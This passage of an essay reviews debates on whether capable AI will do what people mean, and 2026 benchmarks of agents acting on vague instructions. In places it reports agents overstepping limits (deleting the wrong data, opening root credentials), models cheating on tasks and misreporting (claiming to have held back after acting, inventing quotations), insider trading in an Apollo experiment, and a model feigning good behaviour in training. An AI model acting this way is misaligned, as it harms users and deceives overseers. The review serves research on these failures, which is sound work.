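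Loosemore argues that an AI able to overpower humanity would have to reason extremely well, and would therefore know that its own reasoning can fail. It would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities may be off, and that it sometimes has to stop a search early. If its programmers tell it that the drip is obviously a mistake and it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusions as certain while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He adds that a machine that ignored such strong evidence once would have done so many times before, and so would never have become clever enough to be dangerous.

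*The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, a short post from 2013, answers this kind of objection with an example set in a paperclip factory. The owner casually tells his foreman to improve efficiency while he is away, and the foreman plans to take over the country and devote its economy to paperclips. The owner could conclude that the foreman is an idiot and probably no threat to anyone. He couldn't conclude that about an AI that made the same plan. The AI may know exactly what he meant, but it follows the program he wrote, which doesn't require it to do what he meant.

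This answer works because Loosemore treats an unintended goal as if it were a mistaken belief. An AI that knows it is fallible should doubt whether the drip would increase pleasure. But when its programmers say they never wanted the drip, it can agree with them and still have the goal of maximising pleasure, because it has no false belief to correct. A commenter on Loosemore's essay asked why a machine programmed to maximise one quantity would switch to another on learning that its programmers would have preferred that one. Loosemore replied that the essay had already dealt with this, but its point about fallible reasoning doesn't give the machine a reason to switch.

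Loosemore makes a better point about design, which is that engineers could add code that compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended and stops the AI if the two don't match. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't check with them first. An AI built with a firm rule to ask before acting would check, but one built only to maximise approval might treat the question as an obstacle.

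So engineers could in principle build an AI that defers to people, as the formal models of deference also suggest. But they would have to design it to defer, because intelligence alone doesn't produce deference. The 2013 post concedes the same point when it says that programming an AI to "do what I mean" is "basically the whole of the challenge".

Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up this position in 2013 by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. He added that programmers have to give the AI its goal at the start, when it is still too simple to understand them, so they can't ask the finished AI to help write that code. By the time it understands what they meant, it already has a goal, and it will judge any proposal to change that goal by the goal itself.

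### What language models changed

In the comments on the paperclip post, one person suggested that an AI could follow the likely meaning of its orders. Another replied that nobody knew how to turn "likely meaning" into code. Ten years later, anyone could type a loosely worded request into GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and usually get what they meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

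Barnett distinguishes between understanding what people value, specifying it and caring about it. An AI might understand what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. A specification is a function people can use to tell how good or bad any outcome would be. An AI that cares would also act to bring about the good outcomes. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He claims progress mainly on specification, because when people ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, its answers are nearly as sensible as an ordinary person's, and everyone can read them.

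Barnett quotes a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares to show that MIRI had also expected the specification to be hard. Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also cites a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become this good with language so early.

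Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that because human values are complicated, a lot of information has to end up in an AI's preferences, and that an AI can have this information in its predictions without having it in its preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but don't solve the problem that makes it hard to build.

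By May 2024 Yudkowsky had also added a note at the top of the Outcome Pump essay, saying that the essay isn't about AI and makes no claim about what an AI could understand. One reviewer of the exchange with Barnett found this implausible and still read the essay as a parable about AI. The text supports Yudkowsky on the second point, since the pump doesn't understand anything. For the same reason, the essay is weak evidence about systems that understand a great deal, whether or not it is read as a parable about AI.

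Barnett replied that he had never accused anyone of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Another participant then summed up his point as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and thinks more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model built into the system could share all its information. That difference affects the quality of the advice, but the system still has to act on it.

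A further objection in the same discussion was that as a model learns more about the world, human values become easier for training to pick out, but so does every other goal. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, the outcome depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals. Some rivals fit the data perfectly, because an AI with an unrelated long-term goal could behave well during training to pursue that goal later. Better understanding of people doesn't rule this out, although the commenter allowed that simply predicting text might be an easier goal for training to find than a deceptive one.

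The argument about timing has fared worse. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing at the start of their training, so they need to understand early on what people mean by words like "helpful" and "honest". Bensinger pictured programmers who had to write down a goal for a system that couldn't yet understand them. Developers can now train a system towards goals whose concepts it already understands. The same post notes that a system can understand those concepts without being motivated by them.

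In a review of his own post a year later, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, instead of taking them to a literal extreme. He is right about ordinary requests, and stories about brooms and genies are a poor guide to how such a model will handle a request to fill a cauldron. But his evidence doesn't show what a much more powerful system would do with a plan that its users can't check.

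Some people go further than Barnett and argue that intent alignment is largely happening, meaning that current AI systems try to do what their developers want. They point out that more intensive training has so far made models better at following instructions, and that models seldom act badly when their instructions clearly forbid it. They cite an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acted as a stock trader. Its colleagues told it about a coming merger, warned that using the tip would be insider trading, and then said everyone was counting on it, and the model bought the shares. On the optimistic reading, the model had worked out what its managers secretly wanted. The insider trading almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour.

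If that reading is correct, the model had trouble with an ambiguous message, but clear instructions don't always work either. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when the prompt told it to report such tasks instead. Users have also complained that a chatbot invented quotations from a scanned document it couldn't read. They disagree about whether to call this lying, but a request for real quotations is hardly ambiguous. Current systems follow people's intentions far better than the older stories suggested, but not well enough to show that they always try to.

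### Trying to help and getting it wrong

An AI can also fail a person while trying to help her. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) separates an AI's intent from its competence, a distinction the researcher Paul Christiano made in 2018. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the human wants. To behave well, it must also be competent, which includes working out what the human wants. When an intent-aligned AI gets something wrong, it does so by mistake and not out of malice.

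The phrase "trying to do what she wants" has two readings. Suppose the visitor wants to fly home. On the first reading, the program is aligned only if it is trying to get her home. On the second, which is the one Christiano means, it is aligned if it is trying to do whatever she wants, even if it wrongly believes that she wants to stay. An AI that plots against its user in secret because it knows she would object is not aligned on either reading.

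The combinations look like this:

| | Tries to do what she wants | Pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what she wants | An assistant that keeps her seat | The paperclip AI |
| Is wrong about what she wants | The program that gives up her seat | A cost-cutting program that also misreads her "yes" |

The travel program is in the bottom-left cell. Yudkowsky and Barnett argued mainly about systems in the right column and how hard it is to keep an AI out of it. The visitor could still lose her seat even if they settled that question.

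Intent alignment does make such a mistake easier to fix. If she writes "no, I meant until four", an aligned program will try to get her seat back. The same correction wouldn't change what the paperclip AI does, because it already knew what she meant. But correction helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so Wiener's point about fast and irrevocable actions still applies.

The distinction is not always clear. A helper who never checks anything isn't trying very hard, so at some point carelessness counts against the claim that it is trying at all, but nobody has said exactly where that point is. *Alignment of Language Agents* notes that researchers don't know how to define an AI's intent mathematically, and that it is unclear whether the systems of its time had any. A participant in the debate over Barnett's post raised a similar problem, asking how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely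 predicts human preferences and doesn't share them.

### Facts nobody mentioned and choices nobody has made

Better understanding does prevent many misreadings. If the visitor writes "cancel tonight" and her calendar shows a dinner that clashes with her flight, a capable model will probably cancel the dinner. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) says that grasping the intention behind an instruction may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that communication through language is necessary for reliably aligning an AI's objectives with human values. Even if he is right, such communication may not be enough to align them.

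The words "sort out my evening" don't mention the visitor's school run, so an agent can't learn about it from them, however good its English is. A capable agent might get the information elsewhere, by finding the school run in her calendar or emails, or by noticing that she always flies home on weekdays. If she keeps the school run in her head, the agent can only estimate how likely some such obligation is, and the estimate may be a good reason to ask her.

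The comments on *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot* give an example of how much people leave unsaid. Someone who says "get some chocolate" also means that the helper shouldn't kill anyone, break the law or spend a fortune, and perhaps that it should mention her diet. A good model of people in general is enough to infer that she doesn't want anyone killed, but whether to mention the diet depends on her, and perhaps on her mood.

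Sometimes people don't know what they want. In the same discussion, a commenter says he wants chocolate but also wants not to get fat, and asks which desire the AI should satisfy. Yudkowsky asks whether saving the mother would be worth destroying every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has only eighteen months to live. In his view, an exact enough description of a person's brain would contain the judgments that person would make. But few people have already made a judgment like this one, and their answer might depend on how the question is asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that even a clearly expressed intention can be faulty, so an AI that carries it out perfectly may still do harm.

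Preferences are often unsettled in ordinary life too. Suppose at 15:00 the visitor hasn't decided whether to stay for dinner with a colleague, because the colleague hasn't invited her yet. Even a program that could read her mind would find no decision. It could keep the seat and tell her how long she has to decide.

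## Experiments on agents given unclear instructions

Even an AI agent that understands language very well will receive instructions that leave something open. It can then ask, look for the missing fact, or choose an interpretation and act on it. Researchers can test which response agents tend to choose by giving them the same task in clear and unclear wording. Three benchmarks from 2026, each a set of test tasks with fixed scoring rules, make this comparison on a large scale.

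### One task in clear and vague words

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old files, undoing a release or silencing an alarm. They modelled each job on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. To motivate the benchmark, they cite a case in which an agent deleted a production database at the company PocketOS.

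Each job has one correct action. The files, services and tools stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in how clearly it states what to do (four levels), how exactly it identifies the thing to act on (four levels), and whether it places the job in a contained area or on a shared production system that other people depend on (two levels). This gives 32 instructions for each job and 2,208 in total.

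The paper quotes only fragments of its instructions, such as "the old one", so the table below is a reconstruction. It shows how the wording of one of the 69 jobs, deleting a temporary sample of a dataset, might change under the paper's definitions. The sample's name is invented.

| What changes | Reconstructed instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully clear) | Delete the temporary sample "customers-0612" from the development data store. |
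| The intent becomes vague | The temporary sample "customers-0612" is still in the development data store. |
| The target becomes vague | Delete the old sample from the development data store. |
| The possible damage spreads further | Delete the temporary sample "customers-0612" from the shared production data store. |
| All three | The old sample is still in the production data store. |

If the store holds several old samples, the last instruction doesn't make clear which one the user means or whether she wants it deleted. A careful colleague would ask her before acting.

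After each run, a program compares the system's state with its state before the run. It records a safe success if the agent took the correct action and did nothing else. It records a violation if the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the job needed, for example by emptying a whole folder to delete one sample. Ji and colleagues switched off permission prompts, so the agent's actions took effect without anyone approving them.

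They tested three models in OpenCode, an open harness, and two of the same models in the harnesses that their own developers make:

| Harness and model | Safe success | Violation | Violations among runs in which the agent acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
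| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract says that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. Its results show that this is the share of runs in which the agent acted. Among all scored runs, violations ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%. (The paper also gives a rate of unfinished runs, but it can't be right as defined, because it brings the total for each agent to more than 100%.)

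Which agent looks most dangerous depends on whether violations are counted as a share of all runs or only of runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most violations overall because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked. But in runs where the agent acted, four of the five combinations crossed a boundary about equally often. The share of all runs measures how risky it is to send a vague request. The share of runs in which the agent acted, which is higher, is the relevant figure for a user deciding whether to check the work of an agent that has already acted.

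### Why a vague target did the most harm

Ji and colleagues then looked only at runs in which the agent acted, and compared the clearest level of each aspect with the vaguest:

| Aspect of the instruction | Safe success | Changed the wrong thing | Did more than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, from exact to vague | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent, from clear to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
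| Possible damage, from contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Each row averages over the other two aspects. Even instructions with a clearly stated intent led to a safe success only half the time, because most of them had a vague target.

An agent can often work out what the user wants done if it knows the target. If she names a temporary sample, for example, she probably wants it deleted. But if she asks the agent to delete an old sample and there are five, it can't tell from the request which one she means. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate from the surrounding files and acted on it without confirming. Reading the files more closely wouldn't have helped, because only the user knew which sample she meant.

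Agents became a little more cautious as the target became vaguer, acting in 70.9% of runs with an exact target and 59.5% with the vaguest. That reduction was much too small to make up for their mistakes. Combined with the rates in the table, these figures mean that about 23% of runs with an exact target ended in a violation, compared with about 54% with the vaguest.

How often agents did more than necessary also depended on the kind of job. They did so in 14–38% of runs when the job concerned one separate thing, such as a file or a work ticket, in 60% when it involved deploying software or directing its traffic, and in 77% when it involved infrastructure such as alarms, quotas and log storage. These jobs use settings that many services share, so an agent that tries to silence one alarm can silence others. The 77% is uncertain because the paper lists seven infrastructure jobs, but its discussion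 of limitations gives the number as three.

Signs of high stakes made almost no difference to how the agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared one. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. As in the travel example, agents should be more willing to ask when a wrong guess could cause a larger loss.

Ji and colleagues explain this by whether the vagueness gives an agent something specific to ask about. An agent that sees five old samples can ask "Which one?", but a warning that the system is shared signals danger without pointing to a missing fact. The pattern of questions partly supports this explanation. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer. As the intent became vaguer, Haiku in Claude Code asked more at first, in up to 63.1% of runs, but at the vaguest level it asked in only 49.6%, perhaps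 because it no longer had anything definite to ask about. Its rate of asking also rose from 42.0% to 47.1% when the damage could spread further, though Ji and colleagues describe this result as flat.

Another explanation is that the warning was weak. It had only two levels and existed only in the wording. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same files and services in both cases, and may have given those more weight than a phrase about production. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a user can't rely on the word "production" to make an agent careful, at least with these models, two of which are small.

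### Unclear goals and unmentioned rules

UnderSpecBench counts an unfinished job as neither a success nor a violation, so it doesn't measure how much work gets done. AM-Bench measures that separately. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two earlier benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each, one with full information and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models are more recent than most of those in UnderSpecBench and include GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3.

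Each run lasted at most five minutes, and an agent that asked a question got no reply. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the restrictions in the full version, whether or not it had seen them.

| What the agent was told | Completed | Complied | Success | Asked | Estimated success if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
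| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken. Many of these agents had simply stopped, so this result doesn't necessarily show restraint. In the combination that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, GLM-5.3 in Codex, 112 runs with a missing goal ended this way, and the agent had asked for more information in only 55 of them.

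The scoring behind the success rates for unclear goals is also stricter than it looks. An agent that is told only where a file is, and sensibly asks what to do with it, gets no answer and counts as a failure. The 12.5% is therefore the share of runs in which an agent arrived at the intended task without help, and does not measure how sensibly agents behaved in the other runs.

Repeated runs show how much the agent was guessing when the goal was ambiguous. The same model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.7% of tasks, but in all three on only 10.8%. With full information, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. A user whose vague request worked once therefore has little reason to expect it to work again.

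Ambiguous context made agents search more, and they used an average of 181,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 107,000 when they had full information. They also finished far fewer tasks, so the extra searching seldom found what the instruction had left out.

Leaving restrictions out of the instructions produced the most worrying result, because the agents appeared to work well. They completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full information, but broke the unstated rules every time they completed one. In one task, GLM-5.3 in Codex had to create a storage area, and it succeeded in all three runs with full information and all three without the restrictions. A check of the finished storage area would not have revealed that, only in the runs without the restrictions, it also opened the account profile and a file of root credentials, which give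 access to the whole account.

In the meeting-scheduling task, the version with missing restrictions encourages agents to open files that the full instruction puts off limits, so the 0% doesn't show that agents are careless about rules. The full instruction forbids opening protected profiles and validation files, and the tool descriptions say that this material is private and not needed. The version with missing restrictions leaves out the ban, makes the descriptions neutral, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens those files is following this suggestion, but fails for doing so. The guide that Huang and colleagues used to write the variants allows such suggestions, so other tasks may contain them too.

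A score based on hidden rules can still show how often damage would follow when a user forgets to mention something. The visitor would have lost her seat whether or not the program could have known about it. But the score doesn't show how often an agent ignores clues that a sensible person would notice. The version with ambiguous restrictions comes closer to measuring that, and agents complied in 46.6% of all its runs. In the scheduling task, this version keeps a ban on clearly secret material but describes the protected files as useful for submitting the work, so a reasonable person might have opened some of them.

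### What asking could have recovered

Since no agent got a reply, Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done if their questions had been answered. Whenever an agent asked for information, they replaced its result with the average result that the same model and harness got on the same task when given full information. They left all other results unchanged.

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. Nearly all of those runs had failed, and replacing them would raise the success rate within that group by about 75.5 points. This would add about 24 points overall (0.318 × 75.5), raising success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When restrictions were missing, replacing the runs in which agents asked would raise that group's success rate by about 65 points, but the overall gain would be only 3.2 points because agents asked in just 4.9% of runs.

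Hardly any agent asked about missing restrictions, so the low estimate for them does not mean that such questions are useless. Of the failures that full information could have prevented, the agents' questions addressed 37.0% when the goal was missing and 4.2% when the restrictions were. An agent without a goal has a reason to ask because it can't easily continue, whereas one that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing.

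These estimates are probably optimistic. They assume that the user's answer supplies everything the instruction left out, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. They also exclude anything the agent did before asking, even though asking first matters most of all when an action is irreversible. An agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked for permission would get the same score as one that asked first.

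In both benchmarks, the harness could affect how often an agent asked questions. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its developer's harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, though they didn't test this. In AM-Bench, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Among those three, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness.

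Success on clear tasks was a poor predictor of success on unclear ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller relative GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest average success rates across the six unclear versions. The scoring may partly explain this, since an agent that stops to ask a question can't succeed. But Luna asked less than any other model, and it still ranks last when the estimated value of its questions is added.

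### Telling when to act and when to hold back

An agent could avoid every violation in these tests by refusing to do anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in which that strategy scores zero. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other, a single change to the instruction, the tools or the system means that it should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts also scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

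Two of the benchmark's eight reasons to hold back concern unclear instructions. One is a missing detail, as when someone asks for "the patient's record" without naming the patient. The other is an ambiguous action. Liu and colleagues give the example "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving old messages, deleting them or cancelling subscriptions. Unlike archiving, deleting may not be easy to reverse, so an agent that guesses could do serious harm even if its reading of the request is reasonable.

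Of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs correct, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act but only 59.1% of those in which they should hold back.

Ambiguous actions were harder than missing details. Averaged over the 17 models, the share of correct pairs was about 39% for ambiguous actions and 51% for missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got only a third of the ambiguous pairs right. Across these tests, an agent seems most likely to notice a gap that stops it from carrying on, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the view that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. An agent needs a patient's name before it can send a record, but it can "clean up" a mailbox under any of the three readings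 without running into a problem. In AM-Bench too, agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, and almost never when a restriction was missing.

This is a problem for irreversible actions, because a harmful reading of an instruction can be easy to carry out. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email, with tasks that only ask for a report. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the others, so the prospect of a real effect did not make them more careful. UnderSpecBench found the same pattern by changing a few words about the system, and AgentAbstain found it across different kinds of task, which makes weak wording alone a less likely explanation for the UnderSpecBench result.

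Not every failure to hold back was equally serious. The runs in which an agent should have held back ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without explaining or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last kind is rare but especially harmful, because the user believes nothing has happened. Agents also sometimes acted before they noticed the problem. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which would leave a traveller without her seat. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

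More capable models aren't always better at holding back. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved at this, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek became better at acting and worse at holding back. Whether a model passed one half of a pair barely predicted whether it would pass the other.

AgentAbstain also has weaknesses. It gives a refusal the same credit as a question, although someone who wants her mailbox tidied would much rather be asked what she means. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the agents' replies, but three people who checked 100 of the pairs each rated at least 94% as well designed. Each model attempted each task only once in the main experiment, so any one model's score could be off by about 5.5 points either way. The ranking of models with similar scores is therefore unreliable, but an error of that size is too small to explain the 21-point gap between acting and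 holding back.

### From test scores to ordinary use

The overall violation rates depend heavily on how many vague instructions the researchers chose to include, so they can't be read as the chance (30–45%, say) that a person's vague request to an agent will lead to a violation. In UnderSpecBench, three quarters of the instructions have a less than exact target, because the design gives each of the four levels equal weight. If users instead named the target exactly nine times in ten and left it as vague as possible the tenth time, the overall rate would be about 26%, based on the rates of 23 and 54 violations per 100 runs. If they named it exactly only one time in ten, it would be about 51%. None of the benchmarks measures which of these mixes is closer to real life.

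Comparisons between versions of the same task are more reliable because little changes except the wording. AM-Bench does this well, reporting how each agent performs with full information. UnderSpecBench reports no separate result for its fully clear instructions. Agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted on an exact target, but some of those instructions had a vague intent, so it is unknown how many of these violations would have happened with perfectly clear wording. The experiment therefore shows how violations rise with vagueness, but not how many of them vagueness causes.

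In ordinary use, agents also have information that these tests remove. A user may have mentioned the sample an hour earlier, or her team may always name temporary files the same way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such context would help an agent identify the target, and that people often approve actions in practice. They call their rates a "lower-bound stress test", but both differences should make violations rarer in ordinary use, so it is hard to see why the rates would be a lower bound. On the other hand, each run is short and takes place in a small artificial system. A real agent may work for hours across dozens of connected services while other people change things, which gives it more opportunities to go wrong.

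All three benchmarks end before the agent and user can have a conversation. An agent that asks "Which sample?" gets credit in AgentAbstain but not in AM-Bench, and neither test includes a reply. The tests therefore can't show whether the question was easy to understand. An agent that asked the visitor "Will you stay?" would count as having asked, but the results wouldn't show the misreading that lost her the seat. The tests also don't measure how soon users would tire of answering, although AgentAbstain penalises agents that hold back when the instruction is clear.

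None of the three experiments includes people doing the same tasks. A new employee told to "delete the old sample" might ask which one, or check the dates and delete the oldest. Without knowing how often people would guess, we can't easily tell whether agents guess unusually often. Liu and colleagues list a human baseline as future work, partly because it would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from tasks that are unclear to everyone.

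## Experiments on getting an AI to ask first

In UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench, agents asked about unclear instructions in fewer than half of their runs. Developers can try to change this by writing down when a model should ask, by training it to ask useful questions, or by checking its actions before they take effect. Some newer tests include a simulated user who answers the agent's questions, so researchers can measure how much asking helps.

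### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes between harm a model causes by misunderstanding a task and harm it causes by understanding the task but carrying it out badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

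This rule fits the travel case well. Giving up the seat depends on assuming the visitor is staying overnight, while looking up hotel prices does not. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how doubtful an assumption must be before it asks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explanation from March 2026, puts more weight on proceeding. It says a model working as an agent is expected to fill in details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. A model can do both by choosing a file name without asking but checking before it deletes anything. The hard cases lie in between, and neither rule specifies how serious an effect must be before the model should stop.

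A clear request can also be based on a mistake, such as an email address that doesn't exist. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Written rules don't determine behaviour by themselves. In UnderSpecBench, the same OpenAI model asked three times as often in one harness as in another.

### Rewarding questions by what they reveal

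Training is one reason models answer when they should ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, point out that developers mainly train language models to answer questions and give them little guidance on when to ask one. Training examples also tend to reward fluent wording, but a fluent question may not elicit useful information, so models fall back on safe, general questions.

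Deng and colleagues trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that describe the customer's goal and are hidden from the agent, which starts with only a vague request. Each time the agent uses a tool and sees the result, the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes one question or indicates that none is needed.

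Ideally, the clarifier would assign a probability to every goal the customer might have, then choose the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most on average. That average reduction is called the question's expected information gain. Nobody can calculate it here because there are far too many possible goals and answers. But during training, the researchers know the customer's true goal. They write it out as text and measure the probability a language model assigns to that text, given the conversation so far. The more the conversation has revealed about the goal, the higher that probability should be.

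The score of a question is the change in this probability:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

Here G is the text of the true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and its answer. A positive score means the exchange made the true goal easier to predict.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. One candidate question is whether she still wants the exchange. When she says yes, the average log-probability of her goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, so the question scores −0.05. Another is how she wants to pay. Her answer includes the gift card number, which raises the average to −2.62, for a score of 0.65. Each token of the goal is then about 1.9 times as probable, on average, as before the question.

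Staying silent changes nothing and scores 0, so the clarifier learns to stop when further questions would probably score below zero. In training, it writes several candidate questions for the same conversation, the simulated customer answers each one, and the clarifier becomes more likely to produce the candidates that score above the group's average. In use, the clarifier has no access to the true goal and can't calculate a score, so it relies on what it has learned about which questions usually help.

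Unlike the rule for when asking is worthwhile, this score leaves out the burden on the user and the loss from a mistake. Learning that the visitor wants a desk in her hotel room could score as high as learning that she is flying home. The score also undervalues confirmation. If nine in ten visitors are staying, asking them to confirm will usually reveal nothing new, even though the tenth visitor's answer saves a seat.

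Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail conversations, then tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent in this table is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model:

| Who asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Small model without this training | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
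| Small model that learned from a grader's ranking of questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Small model that learned from information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the customer explains everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

The third row supports the point about fluent wording. Another language model ranked questions by quality and relevance, and a clarifier trained on those rankings did much worse on the unfamiliar airline tasks. When the reward was information gain instead, the clarifier asked fewer questions and the agent did better.

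In the last row, the agent failed 82% of the tasks even when the customer explained everything, so missing information wasn't its main problem and there was little to gain from asking. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of three points is one and a half tasks.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. (Deng and colleagues report 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points, but their figures for the individual agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4.) The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task and lengthened the work by only 0.3 steps. For DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the strongest agents, the trained clarifier raised success from 33.3% to 39.7%. A larger clarifier without the special training raised it to 39.6%, but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

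Letting an agent ask more questions helps only up to a point. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, the average success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suspect that long exchanges distract the agent with irrelevant text.

The clarifier also asks its questions only after the agent has used a tool, which is too late when the action can't be undone. In the travel case, the seat would already be gone. In one airline task, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", without making clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the whole ticket. The clarifier asked which she meant only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The price was within the limit, but the agent had still acted without the confirmation that the airline's policy required.

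### Checking what an action rests on

A guard that checks actions before they run avoids this timing problem. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, intercepts each action that would change something and looks for evidence to support it. The evidence can come from the user's request, the tools' documentation, or the results of earlier actions. If a check fails, the guard blocks the action, and the agent can then ask the user to confirm or clarify.

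A language model carries out three checks in order:

- Does the tool suit the task? If a user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
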